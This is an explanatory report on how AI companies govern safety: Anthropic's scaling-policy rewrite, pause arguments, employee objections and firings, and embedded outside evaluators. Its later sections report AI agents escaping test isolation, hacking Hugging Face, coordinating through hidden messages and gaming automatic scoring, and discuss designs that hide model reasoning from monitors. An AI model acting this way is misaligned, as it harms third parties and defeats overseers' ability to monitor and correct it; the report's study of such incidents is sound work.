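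Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must carry out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

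Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but could not show that it was dangerous either. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and an extensive laboratory trial with human participants was inconclusive. By the time such a trial finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, a single company could not provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND, for instance, considered protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

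Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year, gives his account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky believed the company could then meet the old requirements only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic therefore changed the requirements before they would have constrained it most.

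Karnofsky also describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because a different answer could have forced Anthropic to stop. He thinks the company made no unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to be rid of the pressure. The manager in the chatbot case also had a reason to want a pass, but here the incentive affected a whole company. Karnofsky's testimony supports a change he wanted, but it is more believable because it is awkward to admit about his employer.

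A company can reduce this pressure by attaching milder consequences to a bad result or by letting someone else judge the result. Anthropic mostly chose milder consequences. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, according to its revision history (Anthropic, 2026). If outsiders had judged whether a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could have kept a stronger consequence without its own staff deciding whether to trigger it.

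Anthropic had also made smaller revisions. In October 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first had to apply its stricter security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Both changes had arguments in their favour. Rushing can make tests worse, and Karnofsky thinks protecting a model's weights from technical staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. But in both cases Anthropic itself rewrote a standard it had found hard to meet.

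Critics raised different concerns about the revision. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reacted badly at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and suggested that Anthropic could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, focused on whether people could trust the company's promises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot could already do.

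In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since February, Anthropic had committed under that policy to a delay only in limited situations.

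### Would pausing alone reduce risk?

Anthropic argues that the world becomes less safe if a careful company stops development, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the argument.

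Whether one developer reduces the risk of disaster by pausing depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful system, and only the first system matters. The careful developer's system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the careless one's would have a 40 per cent chance. If both continue, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent, the average of the two. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one finishes first and the chance rises to 40 per cent.

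Now suppose that each system is dangerous in its own right, for example because criminals could use either one to make a weapon. If both developers release, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 46 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.6). If the careful developer pauses, the chance falls to 40 per cent, so the pause now helps, but only a little. It would help even less if criminals could do everything with the careless developer's system that they could do with the careful developer's.

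Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for the risk of losing control of the first very powerful AI than for ordinary misuse. It also assumes that Anthropic is the more careful developer. Every company in a race can believe that about itself, and the model of the race suggests that this belief makes the race more dangerous.

Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have pushed governments to act. In the first version of the example, suppose a pause could persuade governments to impose safeguards that cut the careless developer's risk to 10 per cent. Pausing would then be the better choice if the chance of persuading them were above 50 per cent. Karnofsky doubts the chance is anywhere near that high while tests cannot show clear danger. He expects most people to see an early pause as a false alarm and to find the next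 warning less convincing.

The two sides also disagree about how rivals would respond to a pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a refusal to cut safety does the most good if the rival learns of it in advance, and a public promise to pause could have served as that notice. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity and keep going at full speed, which would remove most of the benefit.

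Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all its close rivals can show their models are safe while its own safeguards are weaker. It has made no such promise for the most likely situation, in which several rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it right, so a pause in that situation depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time.

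Agreement between developers would avoid much of the problem. Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) called for a coordinated slowdown or pause across countries. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* contrasted this call with the companies' new products and plans to sell shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's tools were by then writing more than 80 per cent of the code it merged, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic's behaviour fits both its stated belief that only a joint pause would help and a simpler commercial motive, and the two cannot be told apart until a joint pause is on offer.

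Support for a joint pause predates the current dispute. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay on policies like Anthropic's, argued that a long, enforced global pause would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if the world were united behind it. It expressed much less confidence in a pause in the West alone that left other countries free to build more chips.

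### Delays and restrictions that held

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its newest models because it could no longer rule out that the models would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The safeguards took a lot of work. Researchers built classifiers, separate AI programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Engineers had to fit them into the product without making it too slow or expensive. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partner companies selling the models used the same protections. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a policy much like the old one, because many busy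 teams had to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

This is the clearest case of a written commitment changing what a company did, at some disadvantage to the company. The evidence comes from Anthropic and its staff, who have reason to speak well of it, but Karnofsky cited the case while arguing against the old policy. He thinks the goal worked because it was ambitious and achievable. The later goals, which he thought required a pause of possibly several years, were not achievable for one company, and Anthropic removed them.

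OpenAI also slowed development of its next model in early August 2026, after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the "critical" threshold in its own framework, The Next Web reported. The company was heading for a share sale, so the delay was probably expensive. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The slowdown came shortly after OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team, which suggests that the company could still act on a serious warning without the old structure. It is impossible to tell whether it would have acted sooner with that structure.

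Both companies paused some tests that summer after models broke out of their test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies added monitoring and other protections during the pauses. These pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than OpenAI's decision to slow a model before release, because they came after the harm and affected tests, which earn no money directly.

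These cases also include the two delays that Kolter testified his committee had formally requested, and the six months that OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. In most of them, the company could expect to resume within a limited time, and either a specific threshold or a visible accident gave people a reason to stop. Anthropic's abandoned pause had no end date and depended on a threshold that nobody could measure well. This difference is a plausible explanation for why some safeguards held, but there are too few cases to confirm it.

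### Ethics suppression and missing cases

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for a situation in which a company keeps its ethics staff, principles and committees, but these have little influence on decisions. Ethics washing, by contrast, concerns the image a company presents to outsiders. Frimpong argues that competition shortens the time for review, divides responsibility among many departments and leaves ethics staff able to advise but not to stop anything.

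He examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. He sorted the evidence into five categories, including how much authority the ethics staff had and whether they could delay a product. He reports that all four companies had visible formal oversight, but that it had less influence than its visibility suggested.

The method cannot support a strong conclusion. Frimpong chose companies partly because they had documented controversies over ethics or governance, so he was almost bound to find some. He included no company under light competitive pressure, which would have helped show whether competition was the cause. He worked alone, so nobody checked whether a second person would sort the evidence the same way. He also interviewed nobody. Some of the sources are too old for the claim. For example, his sources on AI-generated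 misinformation and Meta's open models include a 2018 work, but Meta released its first Llama model in 2023.

Frimpong's treatment of Microsoft is the biggest weakness of his study. He found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI, but concluded that even well-developed oversight can come under strain. If conflict counts as evidence of suppression and its absence as evidence of hidden strain, no company could be a counterexample. Frimpong acknowledges that his work rests on public sources and a single researcher's interpretation, and that it shows patterns rather than intentions.

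The idea describes OpenAI's Superalignment team well, since the team had a generous promise on paper but reportedly never received what it needed. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic changed its rules openly and gave its reasons. It also doesn't easily account for OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, when a safety threshold affected the schedule despite intense competition.

Frimpong's choice of cases is an extreme version of a problem that affects all case records. Reporters write about safeguards that fail, and staff who lose arguments are more likely to go public than staff who win them. Suppose 40 launches each required a costly safeguard, and companies kept it in 30 of them. If the public hears about 60 per cent of the failures and 5 per cent of the successes, it learns of six failures and one or two successes. About 80 per cent of the known cases would then be failures, although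 the true rate was 25 per cent.

Companies can also distort the record in their own favour. They have a reason to announce delays that make them look responsible, and they may say they held a model back for safety when it was not ready. Kolter's testimony is more useful than an announcement in this respect because he gave it in court.

Prevented harms are even harder to count. If OpenAI's slowdown prevented a serious cyberattack, nobody can identify that attack, but the company's managers can estimate the lost revenue.

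## Case records: employees who objected

When a company sets a guideline aside, the staff who have to carry out the decision are usually the first to know. The engineer in the chatbot case could refuse to rerun the test, take the first result to someone above the manager, write to the board, tell an outside body, act with colleagues, or resign and speak publicly. Outsiders learn little about the first few options, because a dispute that ends inside a company rarely leaves a public record. The known cases show that staff can push executives into making public statements within days, but they provide much weaker evidence that an objection has delayed a product.

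| Route | A known case | What it cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A Google researcher would not withdraw a critical paper without discussion (2020) | Her job | The paper appeared anyway |
| Raise it internally | OpenAI staff argued against the company's resistance to regulation (2026) | Nothing publicly known | OpenAI backed two state bills |
| Go to the board | An OpenAI researcher took security concerns to the directors (2024) | By his account, his job | No known change |
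| Tell an outside body | OpenAI staff helped outside evaluators investigate an incident (2026) | Two jobs, for disputed reasons | The evaluators published the scale of the incident |
| Join colleagues | More than 1,300 AI company staff signed a petition (2026) | Little, since executives signed too | OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the idea |
| Resign and speak | An Anthropic researcher called his employers reckless (2026) | Unvested shares | Chief executives called for slower development |

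Refusing is the simplest route but often achieves the least on its own. The manager can give the rerun to someone else, and the launch committee still hears nothing about the first result. Going to the board solves that problem, but it means going over the heads of people who control the employee's job. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his response that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The blogger thezvi finds credible Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext and really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Employees can also report to outside bodies. Whistleblower statutes protect some reports to regulators, but many of the reports that matter most in AI go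 to evaluators or the press.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with four other Google scientists and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Google's managers told the authors to withdraw it or remove their names.

Gebru replied that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that she would resign after an appropriate time if Google refused to discuss it. DatacenterDynamics reported that Google said it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her email. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. Gebru said she had only set conditions. In her account, reported by Fortune (2020), Google fired her over a message to an internal email list in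 which she accused the company of paying lip service to diversity. Her managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

The two accounts agree that she made a conditional threat and that Google ended her employment at once, but they differ on whether the threat was a resignation. For oversight, the more important dispute is about the paper. Dean said it did not meet Google's standards, but members of her team disputed this. According to the Australian Computer Society, a group of Google staff said that the authors had received no written feedback and no chance to revise the paper. If that is right, nobody outside the chain of command could judge whether Google was applying a research standard or suppressing criticism of its products.

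Within days of Gebru's departure, more than 5,300 people, including over 2,200 Google employees, had signed a protest letter. Fortune reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised to investigate how she left. The paper appeared in 2021, but Gebru did not return. She was well known in her field, and a junior researcher in the same position might not have prompted a letter.

### Exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

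In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Unlike Gebru, who could describe what had happened to her, people who signed could not mention that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

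Thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June. Robins-Early reported in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two were current or former Google DeepMind staff. Six withheld their names. The Hill quoted their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

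The signers asked AI companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns
- a culture that allows staff to criticise the company over risks, including to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

Companies have good reason to resist the last one, because it lets an employee decide when the other processes have failed, and a mistake could reveal a valuable secret to a rival. The second is much easier for companies to adopt but protects people less than it appears to. In the chatbot case, only the engineer and the manager knew about the first result, so the manager would have guessed who sent an anonymous report.

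### Departures and a letter in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 and explained in an essay for The New York Times that she objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and she feared that advertising would give the company a reason to influence them in ways nobody yet understands. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a public letter stating that "the world is in peril". He also suggested that it was hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions, according to Scripps News.

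Hitzig's complaint was more useful than Sharma's for holding a company to account, because she named a product decision that others could watch, while he described a general tension. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause later that month, but no public evidence connects Sharma's departure with that decision.

Other employees objected without leaving their jobs. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare. The signers were defending a competitor's restraint, whereas most objectors want their own company to restrain itself. In terms of the race model, they were trying to reduce the advantage their employers could gain by accepting work that Anthropic had turned down.

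### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition stopped companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work.

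On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatures with 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 soon afterwards. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI later counted 1,386, which she guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading companies.

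Signing carried unusually little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, and others may have doubted that their managers' support would last.

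The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the signers he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause. The signers also disagreed about the tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form they should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a badly prepared attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the statement. The petition is good evidence that many insiders worry about speed, but weak evidence of dissent, since it asked nothing of the employers who approved of it.

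### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had signed the petition. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had spent about three years at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make that choice alone. He did not claim that the safety work at either company was fake.

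Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in its value. He still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. His warning was therefore a prediction from a well-placed person, not a report of a broken rule. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile from The Wall Street Journal.

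His resignation drew a much larger reaction than any earlier departure. His post passed 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him publicly, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and kept his job. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. US senators from both parties called for investigations.

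The executives endorsed a position close to one they had already supported. According to a New York Times report in The Irish Times, Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in June, and Altman told his staff he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. The report also lists reasons they might not: both companies were preparing to sell shares, feared that an agreement between them could break antitrust law, and faced strong Chinese competitors. Coxon probably made it easier for executives to state this position and harder for politicians to ignore it, but nobody has shown that he delayed a model.

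### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and had openly criticised the speed or direction of AI development. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes the background. During the summer, some researchers worried that companies would build models that reason without writing their steps down, which would remove one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one,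 which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject. METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the chats with him used disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and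 dismissed them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

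On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety. They denied going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They also denied leaking to The Information, and pointed out that the article had damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

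They claimed in posts published alongside the letter that the grounds were a pretext. Korbak believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*,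 that it had found a pattern of misconduct. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The public still does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or which policy they allegedly broke. OpenAI has not said what the further breach of trust was, and the researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation. The source of the Astra leak is also unknown, and Greenblatt denies being the source. There were rumours inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, but the three say the company never raised this with them.

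Both sides could be partly right, since a company can find a real breach and still treat it more harshly because the employee is troublesome. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal with outsiders or opened email they should not have seen, but it has published nothing about that. Thezvi notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, including the Aschenbrenner case. That record justifies suspicion but does not establish what happened this time. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to stay silent, since the details could expose the secret it was protecting or lead to a lawsuit. An independent reviewer with access to the investigation file could settle much of the dispute without publishing any secrets.

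Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, criticises the timing of the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. He points out that Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising outside evaluation. The sequence is awkward for OpenAI, but the leak inquiry explains it as well as hostility to evaluators does. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Later in October, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff had assessed its safety systems from inside, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

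### What staff may tell outside evaluators

A company has to protect some information. If a rival learns how a new model works, the company may lose an advantage that cost it billions, and careless developers may copy a dangerous design. But evaluators depend on staff who know where the problems are. The conflict is manageable if employees know in advance what they may say, and much harder if they find out when they are dismissed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI maintains that they broke clear policies.

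Vague rules discourage people from speaking even when they have done nothing wrong. Suppose an engineer has 2 million dollars in unvested shares and sees a 5 per cent chance that a frank conversation with an evaluator will end in dismissal. The expected cost of talking is 100,000 dollars, and most of the benefit goes to other people. If a written rule clearly allows the conversation and the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is 2,000 dollars. Becker's arithmetic of deterrence applies to warnings as well as offences. A company can unintentionally discourage warnings by dismissing someone without explaining which rule they broke. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. That is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but it is consistent with this reasoning.

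Anthropic chose a clearer rule. In October 2026 it said that employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the basic designs of its models). Neither result of the chatbot test falls in those categories, so an engineer could report both without asking anyone.

This rule would not have resolved the dispute at OpenAI, because the researchers were worried about the architecture itself. An evaluator needs to know that a new design hides a model's reasoning, but does not always need to know how the design works. A company could let staff report the effect on monitoring while keeping the mechanism secret. It could also name someone to answer borderline questions in writing within a day. A written answer would protect an employee such as Balesni, who says he had permission, and would protect the company if he did not have it.

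Companies also need a rule on which messaging apps employees use. Korbak defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice, and they limit the damage if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy evidence that could clear an employee of leaking. An approved channel with encrypted records that only internal audit can open during an inquiry would protect the messages and preserve the evidence.

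### The case for employee pressure

Employees know about problems before regulators, evaluators or the press. OpenAI staff saw the Hugging Face warning signs weeks before the public heard anything. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that staff pressure matters more as AI development speeds up, because governments may not have time to pass laws. He thinks it works partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear losing staff they need.

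That fear is well founded, because few people can build the most advanced models, and companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that employees believe they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another 25 million dollars to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to the growing abilities of its models. Executives were also reacting to a political backlash, so staff pressure may have been only one of several causes.

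A threat to leave puts more pressure on the company than a memo does, and employees can make it without a regulator or a court. They can therefore impose the consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, which most internal reviewers cannot do.

### Equity, secrecy and the missing mandate

In the largest known use of staff power in AI, OpenAI employees helped bring Altman back in 2023 by revolting against the board that was supposed to oversee him. Staff can defeat an oversight body or support one, and many own shares that gain value when products launch on time.

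Shares also affect who speaks out. Coxon had little to lose by leaving because he was young, had been at Anthropic for four months and kept his OpenAI stock. Axios noted that most researchers who had resigned over safety before him had worked for years and presumably owned vested shares. An engineer who is partway through vesting and has a mortgage or a work visa has more to lose. A star researcher also has more bargaining power than a data annotator, who usually cannot embarrass a chief executive.

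Secrecy limits what the rest can say. Staff risk dismissal or a lawsuit if they give details, and if they keep to their agreements they can describe dangers only in general terms, as Coxon did, so the public has to take their word for it. This favours dramatic predictions over dull, checkable complaints, such as one about a change in the number of attempts in a safety test.

Employees who speak out may also differ from those who do not. If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign the petition. Some of them probably disagreed with it, some were afraid to sign and some never saw it, but nobody can tell how many were in each group. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outside body and published for each company, would be better evidence of what employees think than a list of those who chose to sign.

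These employees are also unelected. Curi quotes a source close to the Trump administration who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policymaking, and reports that officials find companies inconsistent when staff can reverse the companies' positions. Some supporters of faster AI development see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plan for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. They think the plan had help from nonprofits with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Coxon says he decided alone and asked people in that network for advice afterwards. Even without coordination, AI researchers are a small group, and the survey comparing their values with those of ordinary Americans found that their priorities differ from the public's.

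That objection is strongest when employees want to decide the outcome themselves, for example by vetoing a lawful product they dislike. It is much weaker when they pass information to a body with the authority to act. The "Pacing the Frontier" signers did something similar by taking their request to a government. An engineer who sends the first chatbot result to the launch committee needs no public mandate, because the committee still decides.

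## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Staff with a safety concern can now sometimes take it to an outsider who works in the same building. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who publish what they find. Outsiders with deep access have already found weaknesses in the companies' safety systems and errors in a risk report. But the evaluators cannot delay a launch, and the company chooses them and limits what they see.

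### From short tests to longer stays

For several years, outside evaluation mostly meant testing a model shortly before its release. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4, launched in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examined an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* includes the team's warning that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version and on versions the evaluators had trained further themselves. METR later said that its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others had been informal, with no commitments about access.

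In 2025 METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough on its own to manage risk. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Evaluators who see only the model also cannot learn how the company trained it or whether staff follow its rules.

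METR therefore began to examine how companies assess and manage risk. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that the company's models would sabotage its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether the AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

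### The Hugging Face incident and its investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate got onto the internet while it was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards reduced. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to a model that OpenAI used only internally. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. A test before release could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing.

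OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scoring into passing them. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

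The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The extra time improved the report, but OpenAI still set its scope. It asked seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The New York Times reported that the agents had been hacking through various systems for two months, in an article The Indian Express carried as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

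The investigators also could not read the evidence themselves, because it included about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. They gave most of the analysis to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they did not notice the model lying but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The New York Times that the AI analysts were "very credulous" and often adopted the rogue agents' reasoning. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of what the agents intended.

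OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased others. They stated that they had flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledged, as evaluators seldom do in writing, that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

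One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. An investigator with such powers would not need to worry about being invited back.

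### The September pledges and the White House accord

In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for slower progress, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

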